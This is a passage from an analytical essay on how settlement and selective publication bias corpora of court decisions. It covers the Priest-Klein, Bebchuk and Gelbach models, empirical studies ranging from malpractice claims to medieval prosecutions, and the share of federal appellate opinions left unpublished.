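Suppose that losing at trial would cost the shop owner $100,000 in damages and another $100,000 in lost business. With trial and settlement costs as before, he goes to trial only if he puts the customer's chance of winning below 37.5%, whereas with equal stakes he might have gone to trial at anything below 75%. The customer must still put her chance above 25%. The cases that still reach trial are therefore those in which the owner was fairly confident, and because his confidence has some basis in the facts, he wins more than half of them. If manufacturers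 win most of the product liability trials in a corpus, that may be due more to how much they value their reputations than to the quality of the claims.

Priest and Klein thought real courts were close to the limit, partly because they put the settlement rate at 99%. Klerman and Lee argue that the lower rates found later imply larger errors in the parties' estimates. They also find a mistake in how Priest and Klein set the threshold, (C − S)/J. Priest and Klein put it at one-third because plaintiffs' lawyers usually take a third of the winnings. But a client who owes her lawyer a third of any settlement or judgment gets no discount for settling, and the fee leaves out the defendant's costs. Away from the limit, the win rate depends on the mix of disputes, as it did in the shop when σ was 5 minutes.

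### Objections to the model

Accurate estimates are not enough to produce a 50% win rate. Gelbach (2016), in *The Reduced Form of Litigation Models and the Plaintiff's Win Rate*, shows that the result also depends on a balance between the two sides' beliefs. In a simple version of his argument, each side is certain that it will win in 5% of disputes. These disputes go to trial, and the plaintiff wins nine in ten of them. In another 5%, each side is certain that it will lose, and in the remaining 90%, the sides agree about who would win. All of these disputes settle.

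If plaintiffs would win 60% of all disputes, selection has moved their win rate further from 50%, to 90%. Making both sides more accurate does not necessarily bring it closer to 50%. If the disputes with two over-confident sides shrink from 5% of the total to 0.05%, plaintiffs still win 90% of the trials. Priest and Klein rule this out by assuming that both sides' errors have the same distribution. That seems reasonable for two experienced lawyers reading the same file, but less so for a debt collector with thousands of cases and a debtor without a lawyer.

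The model also leaves out bargaining. Priest and Klein assume that the sides settle whenever some amount would suit both, but real negotiators bluff and hold out for more, so some disputes that could have settled go to trial. The sides in the model also never exchange views. If the owner told the customer about a witness who saw him mop the floor, she should revise her estimate. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people who start with the same beliefs, and who come to know each other's conclusions, cannot go on disagreeing. If this applied to lawsuits, every case would settle. Lee and Klerman reply that negotiators may have no incentive to reveal their true views, and that the proof does not apply if the sides started with different beliefs.

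The model also assumes that the plaintiff can always credibly threaten a trial. The customer who thought the spill had been there for 10 minutes had a 2% chance of winning $100,000 and would have had to spend $15,000 on a trial, so the owner could reasonably refuse to pay her anything. This makes little difference to a corpus, because an abandoned claim is no more likely to produce an opinion than a settled one.

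A more serious problem is that, in the model, every dispute ends in a settlement or a trial. Courts also decide many cases on motions, often because the evidence points only one way, so a corpus of opinions should contain more clear cases than the model implies.

### When one side knows more

Lucian Bebchuk and other economists developed rival models in the 1980s. In these models, one side knows the true probability that the plaintiff would win at trial, and the other knows only how common strong and weak cases are. In Bebchuk's version, the uninformed side makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

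Suppose the shop owner knows from his cleaning log whether the customer's chance of winning at trial is 20%, 50% or 80%. The customer knows only that the three are equally likely. Damages are $100,000, a trial would cost each side $10,000, and settling is free. The owner will pay up to his expected damages plus the $10,000 he would save by avoiding trial, which comes to $30,000, $60,000 or $90,000. The customer must choose an amount to demand without knowing which of these is his limit.

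| Customer's demand | Owners who pay | Owners who go to trial | Customer's average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | All | None | $30,000 |
| $60,000 | Those facing a 50% or 80% chance | Those facing a 20% chance | $43,333 |
| $90,000 | Those facing an 80% chance | Those facing a 20% or 50% chance | $46,667 |

The customer's best demand is $90,000. Owners with an 80% chance of losing pay it, and the others go to trial, where she expects $40,000 or $10,000 after costs, depending on the owner. If she demanded more, every owner would go to trial and she would average $40,000. Customers would win 50% of these disputes if all of them went to trial, but they win only 35% of the trials that happen.

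Claims with a 50% chance of succeeding against the owner go to trial here, and so do claims with a 20% chance. Claims with an 80% chance all settle, although they are no further from 50% than the 20% claims are. The closeness of a dispute therefore does not explain whether it goes to trial.

These disputes all look alike to a reader who cannot see what the owner knew. In the odds notation from the first section, the true odds of liability are one to one, the odds among the trials are 35 to 65, and r(x) is about 0.54. A model trained on the trials would learn too lenient a standard, as in the example of the manager's email. If the opinions describe the cleaning log, the trials still give the correct chance of liability for owners with good and middling logs. But the trials include no owners with bad logs, so an analyst has no examples of them to reweight, as with mandatory arbitration.

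If instead the customer has the private information and the owner makes the offer, the owner's best offer is $10,000, only customers with a 20% chance of winning accept it, and customers win 65% of the trials. The win rate has risen from 35% to 65% because the other party now knows how strong the claim is, even though the law and the disputes are the same. Keith Hylton showed in 1993 that the better-informed side generally wins more often in such models. Steven Shavell proved in 1996 that any win rate is possible, depending on the mix of strong and weak cases. Klerman and Lee think it plausible that doctors know more than their patients about whether the doctors are liable. If so, malpractice trials make doctors look more careful than they were.

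In a related group of models, the informed side makes the offer. An owner with a bad log could imitate an owner with a good one by offering very little, so the customer has to reject low offers often enough to make this unprofitable. Gelbach gives the result for one such model, in which an owner with a chance q of losing goes to trial with probability 1 − exp(−(1 − q)/K), where K is the two sides' combined trial costs divided by the damages. With K at 0.2, as in the example, the probability is 98% for an owner with a 20% chance of losing, 92% at 50%, and 63% at 80%. These trial rates are far too high for a real court, but they show that strong claims can be under-represented in a corpus without disappearing from it.

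Gelbach also points out weaknesses in both groups of models. In both, the side that receives an offer can only accept or reject it, even when a counteroffer would serve that side at least as well. Both also rely on the assumption that only one side has private information, which is probably true of few real cases.

### When both sides know something

Klerman, Lee and Liu study a more realistic situation in *Litigation and Selection with Correlated Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (2018). A dismissed employee who sues for discrimination may know better than her employer how her supervisor treated her, while the employer may know better how her work compared with other people's. Each also knows something about what the other knows better, so their views of the case will usually be similar.

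Their example of a traffic accident shows why this overlap matters. The speed limit is 30 mph, and each side can estimate the driver's speed to within about 5 mph. If she was doing 50, the injured person may think 55 and the driver 45, but they agree that she was speeding, so they can settle. If she was doing 30, they may think 35 and 25, so each expects to win. In most versions of the model, close cases are again the most likely to go to trial, even when the sides make explicit offers and draw inferences from what they know about disputes in general.

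The prediction that plaintiffs win 50% of trials is less robust. If the plaintiff makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, she can settle nearly all the cases she would probably lose, and the cases she is almost sure to win also settle. Most of the remaining cases are ones she is likely, but not certain, to win, so plaintiffs win more than half of trials. If the defendant makes the offer, plaintiffs win fewer than half. Klerman and colleagues also consider a procedure in which each side submits a secret figure to a neutral third party, and the case settles halfway between the figures if the defendant's is at least as high as the plaintiff's. The win rate can then be 50% if the sides have equal costs and bargain equally hard, but it can be far from 50% if one is more aggressive.

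A corpus full of close cases can therefore have a lopsided win rate. If plaintiffs win 70% of the decisions on some question, a developer cannot conclude that most defendants were clearly in the wrong. The defendants may have lost narrowly because the plaintiffs had the stronger bargaining position.

It may also be hard to tell from court records which account is right. Gelbach proves that any of these models can be written as a Priest-Klein model in which stakes and costs vary from case to case. To rule out the Landes-Posner-Gould condition, a researcher would need to know what each side stood to gain or lose and what it would have spent, which court records rarely show. Even with that information, Gelbach finds that the data could seldom rule out the condition when few disputes go to trial.

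### Can win rates reveal the law?

Suppose a court shortens the time that owners have to clean up a spill. Priest and Klein predicted that plaintiffs would tend to win as often as before, even though the new standard favours them, because both sides would take account of it when they settled and the disputes left for trial would again be close. The decisions would still record the change, since owners would start to lose over delays that used to be acceptable. A model could therefore learn the new standard from the facts of each case, but not from the win rate.

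Klerman and Lee (2014), in *Inferences from Litigated Cases*, argue that the win rate carries some information about the law. The win rate is constant only in the limit where the sides make no errors, and in that limit no cases go to trial. Whenever there are trials, the errors are large enough to leave selection incomplete, so the win rate reflects some of the change in the law.

The shop example shows how faint this signal can be. With σ at 5 minutes, moving the standard from 20 minutes to 15 raises the share of disputes that customers would win if all went to trial from 31% to 44%, but the win rate in actual trials rises only from 41% to 42%. A researcher would need several thousand trials under each rule to be sure of such a small difference. Klerman and Lee conclude that the effect is detectable in samples of reasonable size for a wide range of plausible assumptions, but this example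 suggests that it won't always be. The calculation also assumes that owners behave as before. If they cleaned up sooner under the new rule, the win rate might not rise at all.

Klerman and Lee's argument also depends on how the law affects the mix of disputes. In the Priest-Klein model, a log-concave distribution of disputes is enough to ensure that a more pro-plaintiff law raises the win rate. However, Lee and Klerman note that a pro-plaintiff change may lower the win rate if the sides make very small errors and know the distribution of disputes.

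For the private-information models, Klerman and Lee use a condition called the monotone likelihood ratio property. It holds if the frequency of each type of claim under the new law, divided by its frequency under the old law, rises with the strength of the claim. Gelbach uses an example with three types of claim to show what can happen when this condition fails, and his example fits the owner with the cleaning log. The table below shows two different changes in the law, each of which gives a quarter of all claims a better chance of winning than the 20% they had before.

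| Situation | Claims with a 20%, 50% and 80% chance, out of 12 | Customer's best demand | Share going to trial | Win rate if all went to trial | Win rate at trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original law | 4, 4, 4 | $90,000 | 67% | 50% | 35% |
| Weak claims become strong | 1, 4, 7 | $90,000 | 42% | 65% | 44% |
| Weak claims become even | 1, 7, 4 | $60,000 | 8% | 57.5% | 20% |

Both changes favour customers, but only the first raises the win rate at trial. When weak claims become strong, the ratios are 0.25, 1 and 1.75, which rise as the condition requires. When weak claims become even, the ratios are 0.25, 1.75 and 1, and the condition fails. There are now so many claims with an even chance that the customer does better to lower her demand to $60,000 and settle those as well. Only the weakest claims go to trial, and the win rate falls from 35% to 20%.

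Gelbach concludes that assuming Klerman and Lee's condition is little different from assuming that selection does no harm. His argument is strong because nobody outside the negotiations can observe how a change in the law altered the mix of strong and weak claims. The share of disputes going to trial provides some evidence. If it falls from 67% to 8%, a researcher should recognise that settlement behaviour has changed and that the win rate may be misleading, but cannot tell from the fall which way the law moved.

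Gelbach's objection to log-concavity is less convincing. He observes that Student's t distribution with 50 degrees of freedom is not log-concave, even though its graph is almost indistinguishable from that of the normal distribution, which is. But log-concavity is only a sufficient condition, so the win rate may still move in the right direction without it, and a curve so close to the normal one will usually give similar results. His other point is harder to answer. The position of a dispute on Priest and Klein's line is an abstraction, so it is unclear what evidence could show that its distribution has the right shape.

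Real win rates can change greatly without a clear cause. Lahav and Siegelman (2019) examined the plaintiffs' win rate in all federal civil cases that ended in a judgment for one side, with or without a trial. The rate fell from 70% to 30% in the ten years from 1985, and they could not fully explain why. The law may have become less favourable to plaintiffs, plaintiffs may have brought weaker claims, or defendants may have begun to settle more of the strong ones. A model trained only on outcomes would treat all three as evidence that courts had come to expect less of defendants.

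## Testing the settlement models against court records

Lahav and Siegelman could not explain the falling win rate because they had data only on cases that ended in a judgment. Most tests of the settlement models have the same weakness. Klerman points out in *The Selection of Thirteenth-Century Disputes for Litigation* that a critic can respond to any finding about tried cases by saying that the settled cases might look identical. To answer the critic, a researcher has to find out how the settled cases would have ended at trial, which very few records make possible.

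### Malpractice claims that experts reviewed

In a 2007 study by David Studdert and Michelle Mello, experts read the files of medical malpractice claims, both settled and tried, and decided whether each one involved a medical error. Of the claims that involved an error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of the others. Klerman and Lee consider the study perhaps the best test of whether trials are a random sample.

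If 1,000 claims were divided evenly between errors and sound treatment, 50 of the error claims and 115 of the others would go to trial at these rates. A model that used those trials to estimate how often an accused doctor had made an error would get 30% instead of 50%. Localio and colleagues had already found that very few negligently injured patients make a claim. Most negligent treatment is therefore missing from trial records, first because patients don't claim and then because the good claims settle.

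The result fits both private information and unequal stakes, since doctors probably know more than their patients and also have a reputation to lose. Klerman and Lee note that either could explain malpractice plaintiffs' low win rate at trial. The comparison also leaves open whether the tried claims were close, because it shows only which side of the line they fell on.

### Verdicts in cases that had already settled

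Klerman's evidence comes from criminal cases in thirteenth-century England, where victims or their relatives brought many of the prosecutions. The victim could drop the case, or settle with the accused and keep the money. After 1239, judges began sending the accused to a jury in many of these cases anyway. The jurors were local men who were supposed to know the facts already, so they could give a verdict without the victim's help.

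In a Bedfordshire case from 1247, a man called John accused Ivo Quarel and others of wounding and imprisoning him. John had challenged them for fishing on someone else's property. They hit him with a hatchet, took him by boat to Ivo's house, dragged him in through a window and handed him to the sheriff as a burglar. John and Ivo had settled by the time the judges arrived. The jurors reported both the settlement and what Ivo had done, and Ivo had to promise the king forty marks, about $40,000 in 2011 money.

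Modern records never include a verdict on a case that has already settled, but Klerman found 240 cases from 1239 to 1263 whose records show both the verdict and whether the victim dropped, settled or litigated. In these records, a "partly guilty" defendant was guilty of a lesser offense than the one charged, such as a simple beating instead of maiming.

| What the victim did | Cases | Innocent | Partly guilty | Guilty as charged |
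|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped the case | 57 | 74% | 5% | 21% |
| Settled | 60 | 10% | 8% | 82% |
| Litigated | 123 | 33% | 30% | 37% |
| All | 240 | 37% | 19% | 45% |

In the original study, 82% of defendants who settled were guilty as charged, compared with 37% of those who litigated. Klerman and Lee's 2025 review swaps these percentages, but its later remark that prosecutors won few of these trials fits only the original figures.

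Klerman argues that defendants had more at stake than victims. A convicted defendant usually paid a large fine to the king, and the victim received none of it. Victims brought only a third as many prosecutions when judges stopped respecting settlements, which suggests that a conviction alone was worth much less to them than a payment. Priest and Klein's model predicts that defendants in this position will settle the cases they are likely to lose. But defendants also knew better than anyone whether they were guilty, so a model with private information predicts the same thing. In the published version of the study, *The Selection of 13th-Century Disputes for Litigation*, Klerman (2012) concludes that the verdicts are consistent with both kinds of model.

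Priest and Klein's model leaves out dropped cases, but these matter here because they offset the settlements. Victims mostly dropped cases against innocent defendants and settled cases against guilty ones. Among the 240 defendants, nearly equal shares of the guilty as charged (43%) and the innocent (45%) went through a litigated trial, compared with 82% of the partly guilty. Someone who read only the litigated verdicts would get the share of innocent defendants about right (33% instead of 37%) but would greatly overestimate the share who were partly guilty (30% instead of 19%).

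The balance between dropping and settling depends on which verdicts the clerks wrote down. The clerks recorded no verdict in 53% of the settled cases, and in another 100 cases the jurors did not report whether the victim had settled or dropped the case. If the settled cases without a verdict resembled the rest, guilty defendants would be about two-thirds as likely as innocent ones to have a litigated trial, and partly guilty defendants would still be far more likely than either. Jurors may also have treated a settlement as a sign of guilt, which would make the 82% too high.

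The medieval percentages can't be applied to a modern court. Victims litigated about half of these cases, perhaps because a trial without lawyers was cheap and the judges fined people for settling. But dropped cases could well have the same offsetting effect today, and a study that compares only trials with settlements would miss it.

### What New York plaintiffs received

In *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City*, Helland, Klerman and colleagues (2017) analysed the closing statements that New York lawyers filed from 2004 to 2013. They found that 84% of cases settled and that judges decided very few on motions. On average, plaintiffs recovered almost exactly the same amount whether they settled or litigated. The statements do not show who was in the right.

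Helland, Klerman and Lee (2018), in *Maybe There Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, compared the whole range of payments as well as the average. They multiplied each trial award by the overall chance that a plaintiff wins, so if plaintiffs won 40% of trials, an award of $100,000 would count as $40,000. The adjusted awards and the settlements had very similar distributions. This could mean that selection in these cases is small or absent. Every existing model of litigation predicted some selection, so they built one that predicts none.

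Settled and tried cases can have matching payments even if the cases themselves differ. Suppose every settled claim was certain to win $50,000 and every tried claim had an even chance of winning $100,000. Payments in the two groups would match after the adjustment, even though only the tried cases were close. That would be an odd coincidence, however. If damages were the same in every case and the settled claims were a mixture of sure winners and sure losers, settlements would be either large or tiny, and the adjusted awards would fall between them. The New York data do not show this pattern, so they are evidence against strong selection, at least among claims that contingency-fee lawyers thought worth taking.

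In 1999, Leandra Lederman compared settled and tried cases in the United States Tax Court and found that cases with more money at stake were more likely to go to trial. A corpus of tax trials would therefore overstate the amount usually at issue in tax disputes, but the New York statements give no reason to expect the same of injury trials.

### Tests that use only the tried cases

Researchers without information about the settled cases have usually just tested whether plaintiffs win half of all trials, and nearly all find that they don't. Klerman and Lee explain why this doesn't refute Priest and Klein, who predicted 50% only when the parties have equal stakes and estimate the outcome very accurately. Testing the other version of the prediction, that selection moves the win rate closer to 50%, requires knowing who would have won the settled cases. When Priest and Klein found win rates far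 from 50% in their own data from Cook County, Illinois, they mostly blamed unequal stakes. Nobody had measured the stakes in those cases, so this explanation was hard to disprove.

Joel Waldfogel designed a better test in 1995. If trials are rare because both sides predict outcomes accurately, plaintiffs should win about half of them, but where trials are common the win rate could be almost anything. As predicted, Waldfogel found that plaintiffs won very close to half of trials where only about 10% of cases were tried, and that the win rate varied widely where trials were more common. In the shop example, the win rate also moved towards 50% as trials became rarer.

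Klerman and Lee regard Waldfogel's pattern as evidence for the fifty-percent limit. The pattern is hard to explain if only one side has private information. In one version of the cleaning-log example, for instance, 8% of disputes went to trial and customers won only 20% of them. But Gelbach's objection that accuracy alone does not force the win rate to 50% also applies here, so the pattern may not hold in fields Waldfogel did not examine.

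In 1996, Daniel Kessler, Thomas Meites and Geoffrey Miller tested the effect of stakes by comparing win rates across many types of case. As Priest and Klein predicted, plaintiffs' win rate was lower where defendants had more to lose, by 3.8%. The evidence is weak, because a difference this large would arise by chance between 5% and 10% of the time if stakes had no effect. Researchers also seldom know what is at stake in an individual case, so they guess from its category, for example by assuming that a malpractice verdict hurts a doctor more than it helps the patient.

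Most of the other factors that Kessler and his co-authors tested had a clearer effect, including private information, high stakes for both sides, and disagreement about damages instead of liability. For example, if shops admit fault for customers' broken wrists and dispute only how much to pay, the customers will win nearly every trial, however close the argument over money. A model trained on the outcomes of such trials would classify the shops' conduct as clearly unlawful, when the customers won because the shops didn't contest liability.

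Klerman and Lee know of only one article, by Siegelman and Donohue, that tests whether the win rate carries any information about the quality of the cases. Siegelman and Donohue reasoned that workers who lose their jobs in a recession take longer to find new ones and so are more willing to sue on a weak claim. If settlement removed the effect of these weaker claims on the win rate, plaintiffs would win as often in a recession as at other times, but they won less often. The test assumes that claims in a recession are weaker, which Siegelman and Donohue could not check directly.

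Klerman and Lee also cite many studies in which outcomes vary with the judge's race, gender or appointing president. If parties fully adjusted their settlements to the judge, these differences would disappear. The studies therefore support their view that selection is incomplete, but they don't show what caused any particular change in the win rate.

### Forecasting ordinary civil cases

These researchers all had to infer a case's uncertainty from what happened to it, whereas Lera and colleagues tried to measure it while the case was still open. They trained a program on the earliest 82,176 of their 102,721 civil cases and tested it on the latest 20,545. At each filing or court order, the program estimated the chances of a plaintiff win, a plaintiff loss and a settlement. It used only what was on record by then, including the area of law, the kinds of party and how the most similar earlier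 cases had ended.

The outcome the program rated most likely was correct for 61% of the documents in the test cases, compared with 45% for always guessing settlement. When the program gave a win or a loss more than a 90% chance, it was right at least 95% of the time, but it gave a chance that high for only about one document in twenty. Its accuracy fell to 54% when Lera and colleagues trained it on some states and tested it on others.

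These results bear on an old disagreement about how many cases are hard. Judges tend to say that few of the cases before them are hard, while selection models imply that most easy cases settle or never reach a court. Lera and colleagues find that few filed cases have outcomes that are clear from the record. They treat the share of near-certain forecasts as a minimum for the share of legally easy cases, because a legally easy case can look uncertain when the file lacks an important fact.

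To compare cases, they calculated the entropy of each forecast, a standard measure of how evenly it spreads its probability:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃),

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities of the three outcomes and the logarithm is natural. A forecast of 95%, 3% and 2% has an entropy of 0.23, a forecast of 60%, 30% and 10% has 0.90, and an even three-way split has the maximum of 1.10.

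The average entropy rose from about 0.77 for the earliest documents to 0.88 for the latest because cases that were easier to predict ended early, through settlement, default or dismissal. Cases that would last a long time were already harder to predict at the first filing. When Lera and colleagues compared cases of the same final length, the average stayed between about 0.82 and 0.84.

This resembles the selection that Priest and Klein described, except that it continues throughout a case instead of happening once, just before trial. A developer who collects documents filed late in litigation will therefore get harder cases than one who collects complaints, even from the same court. Additional filings did not make the outcome clearer on average, so the later documents would not offset this difficulty.

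Lera and colleagues' findings do not fit Priest and Klein's model, which predicts that clear cases settle most readily. About a quarter of the documents with the lowest entropy came from cases that eventually settled, compared with more than half at low to intermediate entropy and about a third at the highest. Courts therefore decided or dismissed most of the clearest cases, as well as most of the least certain ones.

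Lera and colleagues suggest that many clear cases are never really contested. A defendant who is sure to lose may not respond, and a judge can quickly dismiss a hopeless claim. In the models, both sides always bargain. When one side doesn't, a clear case ends in a judgment instead of a settlement. This fits the state court figures, in which default judgments outnumbered recorded settlements by two to one.

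Lera and colleagues also warn that the entropy measure itself partly produces the low settlement rates among the most and least certain forecasts. The program forecasts three outcomes, one of which is settlement. Its nearly certain forecasts are usually of a win or a loss, so few of those cases will settle. Its most uncertain forecasts give settlement a chance of about one in three, so if they are accurate, about a third of those cases will settle. The researchers found similar results with a simpler measure, one minus the probability of the most likely outcome, but that measure also depends on the chance of settlement.

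The program's near-certain forecasts were of wins and losses, although the method could also have produced near-certain forecasts of settlements. Even this pattern may have a less interesting explanation, because some of the plaintiff losses in the data are probably unrecorded settlements. A program that forecast only which side would win, and left out settlement, would give a cleaner test. Lera and colleagues propose one, along with separate categories for defaults, dismissals, summary judgments and trials.

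Predictability varied greatly by field. Injury cases and other torts were the most predictable, while property, intellectual property and business cases were the least. Cases were also harder to forecast when either side was a corporation. Waldfogel, however, had inferred that tort outcomes were more uncertain than those of contract and property cases. Lera and colleagues point out that he was estimating the parties' uncertainty in cases that reached trial, while they looked at all filed cases. Both findings could be correct if the predictable torts end early and only the doubtful ones are tried. In that case, training a model on tort trials would expose it to a much more contentious body of law than the one that governs most injuries. The two studies also differ in period and method, so this is only one possible explanation.

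Extra information helped the program mainly with cases that were already fairly clear. Adding the facts of the case, the outcomes of similar cases and the records of judges and law firms improved accuracy by up to nine percentage points in the easier groups but did not improve it in the hardest. Lera and colleagues cannot tell whether the law is unsettled in those hardest cases or the deciding facts never appear in the file. Someone trying to learn how contested a norm is would need to know which, because a slip-and-fall case can be impossible to forecast when nobody knows how long the spill was there, even if everyone agrees on how long is too long.

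### Forecasting the Supreme Court

In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) used forecasts to test Priest and Klein's idea directly. He trained a language model on United States Supreme Court cases from the 2010 through 2023 terms and had it predict the outcomes of the 56 cases in the 2024 term. The inputs were the lower court's decision, the written briefs and the oral argument. The model predicted 82% of the outcomes correctly. The Court reversed in 41 of the 56 cases, so always guessing reversal would have been right 73% of the time.

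For a test of selection, the predicted probabilities matter more than the number of correct guesses. If one side wins half of all cases, each case may have been evenly balanced, or half may have been sure winners and half sure losers. The win rate can't distinguish these possibilities, but calibrated forecasts might. Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Stiglitz reports that his model is fairly well calibrated, although 56 cases are too few to check this closely.

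The predicted chances of reversal clustered a little above 50%, with an average of about 65%, and very few were near 0% or 100%. Stiglitz concludes that the results largely support Priest and Klein after an adjustment for the Court's choice of cases. The justices tend to accept cases that they think the lower court got wrong, which would push the chances of reversal above 50%. This adjustment is an interpretation, since he neither estimates how far the Court's choices should move the average nor removes their effect from the forecasts.

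The bigger problem is that a calibrated forecast can be uncertain because the forecaster is ignorant. Someone who knew nothing about the individual cases and gave each one a 73% chance of reversal would have been perfectly calibrated for this term, but would have identified no sure losers. Stiglitz's model uses more information than that, but it has a similar weakness. It correctly predicted only one of six cases in which the justices unanimously upheld the lower court, probably because it defaults to reversal when it has little other information. The justices were unanimous in 23 cases that term, which is a reason to doubt that most of the cases were as finely balanced as the forecasts imply, though unanimity doesn't prove that the parties could have foreseen the result.

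The model also makes its forecasts after oral argument, long after the parties had to decide whether to settle. When Stiglitz removed the argument from the data, the model's accuracy fell to 71%, slightly below the accuracy of always guessing reversal. The forecasts therefore don't measure how uncertain the parties were when they were deciding whether to settle.

Criminal procedure cases had the lowest average chance of reversal, at 54%, and economic cases had the highest, at 69%. Stiglitz suggests that criminal defendants pursue weaker claims because their liberty is at stake. In Priest and Klein's model, high stakes have the opposite effect, because the side with more to lose settles its weak cases. A convicted prisoner usually has nothing to offer the prosecution in return for dropping the conviction, so he may as well appeal. The effect of stakes on a corpus thus depends on whether the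 side with more to lose can settle its weak cases. The sample has only 10 criminal procedure cases, so the difference may be due to chance.

Stiglitz proposes a stronger test that nobody has yet run on these cases. A model that used only information available for all appeals could forecast outcomes both for cases that stopped at the lower appeal court and for those that went on to the Supreme Court. If the cases that stopped were much more predictable, that would be evidence of selection regardless of how uncertain the forecasts are overall.

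### How close decided cases are

The best-supported claim is that disputes that go to trial are not a random sample. Malpractice claims and medieval prosecutions show this directly, and the New York payments are the main evidence against it. Klerman and Lee agree, and they consider the evidence for the fifty-percent predictions weak and partly negative. A developer should not infer that the cases in a corpus are close because plaintiffs win half of them, or that they are not close because the win rate is different.

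Researchers have to measure the direction of selection separately in each field. If medical error is a fair guide to liability, r(x) for malpractice trials is about 0.43 (10% divided by 23%), and multiplying the odds of liability among the trials by 2.3 would correct the distortion. The same correction would probably make estimates for New York injury cases less accurate, because trials and settlements there are already similar. It could also be wrong for malpractice if plaintiffs drop many claims that involve no error, as the medieval victims did.

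Decided cases tend to be close cases, but not all of them are. The partly guilty defendants, Waldfogel's win rates and the difficulty of long-running lawsuits are all evidence of the tendency. But 23% of malpractice claims without an error went to trial, and courts disposed of most of the civil cases that Lera and colleagues could forecast with confidence. Many of those clear cases end in a default or a brief dismissal, which gives a judge little reason to write an opinion. Published opinions may therefore include a larger share of close cases than court decisions as a whole.

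## Measuring what publication leaves out

Judges decide many cases without publishing an opinion, and often without writing one. The resulting selection effect is easier to measure than the one from settlement, because every filed case has a docket. A researcher can take a list of dockets, check which cases appear in a corpus, and compare those with the missing ones.

### What makes an opinion "unpublished"

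Before the Second World War, the federal courts of appeals published almost all their final decisions (McAlister 2021, *Missing Decisions*). Appeals then rose from 3,899 in 1960 to 65,418 in 2005, while judgeships rose only from 68 to 167 (Brown, Ford and colleagues 2021, *Is Unpublished Unequal?*). In 1964 the Judicial Conference, which sets policy for the federal courts, resolved that judges should publish only opinions "of general precedential value". It later asked each circuit (a regional court of appeals) to write its own publication plan, and there is still no national rule on which opinions to publish.

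An unpublished opinion is one that the court designates as non-precedential, so later courts don't have to follow it. These opinions save time because judges can write briefly for parties who already know the facts. Most circuits used to prohibit or discourage lawyers from citing them. In *Anastasoff v. United States* (2000), a panel of the Eighth Circuit held that judges had no constitutional power to deny precedential effect to their decisions. The full Eighth Circuit vacated that decision later the same year because the government had agreed to pay the taxpayer. In 2001 the Ninth Circuit took the opposite view in *Hart v. Massanari*, reasoning that choosing which decisions become precedent is part of a judge's job. A national rule has since allowed lawyers to cite unpublished opinions issued from 2007 onwards, but it did not make them binding.

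Judges usually leave an opinion unpublished because they consider the case routine. Brown and colleagues mention other possible motives. Judges may worry that a full explanation would confuse the law or attract criticism, or a divided panel may agree not to publish so that it can reach a result. Some of the hardest cases may therefore go unpublished.

Many unpublished opinions are easy to find, despite the name. The legal publisher West printed them in a series of books, the *Federal Appendix*, from 2001 to 2021. But McAlister found that Westlaw, Lexis and Bloomberg Law lacked about 27% of some 34,000 appellate decisions from a single year. In some years the gap was as large as 40%. Lawyers and scholars had come to assume that these commercial databases held all unpublished opinions.

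The likely cause is a clerical distinction between "opinions" and "judgments". The databases collect decisions that courts label opinions, which are free to download. They do not routinely pay for decisions labeled judgments, which stay in PACER, the federal courts' online docket system. McAlister reports that the missing decisions seem to come disproportionately from the appeals of criminal defendants, noncitizens and people without lawyers.

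One of them is *Jones v. Gelb* (2017). Antonio Jones, a prisoner, alleged that an officer pepper-sprayed him several times while he sat on the ground in leg and arm restraints, soon after knee surgery. The trial judge ruled for the officer without a trial. The First Circuit relied on decisions from other circuits to overturn that ruling, because a jury could find that the officer had acted maliciously. McAlister considers the decision arguably new law for the First Circuit. According to the official statistics, that court did not reverse or send back any other state prisoner's appeal that year, although the statistics count partly successful appeals as unsuccessful. A model trained on the commercial databases could therefore learn that state prisoners in the First Circuit always lost.

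*The Behavior of Federal Judges* explains that trial judges decide most cases without a written opinion, often on procedural grounds. A judge may rule aloud in court or sign a one-line order, and a jury doesn't give reasons for its verdict. Trial judges also have less reason to write for anyone but the parties, because their decisions don't bind other courts. Siegelman and Donohue estimate that judges write a decision in about 35 of every 100 employment discrimination cases filed, and submit 12 to 22 of those decisions for publication.

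### How much the courts of appeals publish

In the year to September 2025, the courts of appeals issued 24,318 decisions on the merits, and 85.9% of them were unpublished, according to U.S. Courts. These figures exclude the Federal Circuit, a specialised court that hears patent appeals among others. The table shows five of the twelve circuits counted.

| Circuit | Decisions | Published | Unpublished | Unpublished and without reasons |
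|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 572 | 218 | 61.9% | 15 |
| Seventh | 1,107 | 338 | 69.5% | 0 |
| Eighth | 1,885 | 403 | 78.6% | 995 |
| Fifth | 3,103 | 401 | 87.1% | 6 |
| Ninth | 5,200 | 405 | 92.2% | 0 |
| All twelve | 24,318 | 3,432 | 85.9% | 1,157 |

The Fifth, Eighth and Ninth Circuits each published about 400 opinions, although the Ninth decided nearly three times as many cases as the Eighth. The Ninth Circuit's cases probably weren't that much more routine. Judges may have time for only so many full opinions, so a case's chance of publication would depend partly on how busy the court is. The Ninth Circuit produced 21% of all the decisions but only 12% of the published ones, so a corpus of published opinions under-represents the western states in that circuit.

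The unpublished share has also grown over time. U.S. Courts reports that it was 68% in 1990, 76% in 1995, 82% in 2005, and 87% in both 2015 and 2020. From 1990 to 2025, published opinions fell from about 6,600 a year to about 3,400, even though the courts decided more cases. The courts changed how they count in 2015, so the comparison is approximate, but the trend is too large to be explained by that change. Recent published opinions, like recent trials, are therefore a more selective sample than older ones. If judges now save publication for more unusual cases, the law will appear to have become more contentious.

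### Discrimination suits with and without an opinion

Siegelman and Donohue made one of the earliest direct comparisons of trial court cases with and without a published opinion. They searched the LEXIS database for the docket numbers of all 4,310 employment discrimination cases filed in the federal court in Chicago between 1972 and 1986. They counted a case as published if LEXIS had any opinion from it, whether or not the opinion was precedential. By this definition, 867 cases (20%) were published. They then read the court files for a random sample of published cases and a random sample of unpublished ones.

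| | With an opinion on LEXIS (114 cases) | Without one (105 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Thickness of the file | 5.2 inches | 2.0 inches |
| Certified as a class action | 13% | 2% |
| Alleged age discrimination | 25% | 7% |
| Alleged race discrimination | 48% | 64% |
| Settled | 35% | 68% |
| Average award per plaintiff | $47,907 | $12,375 |
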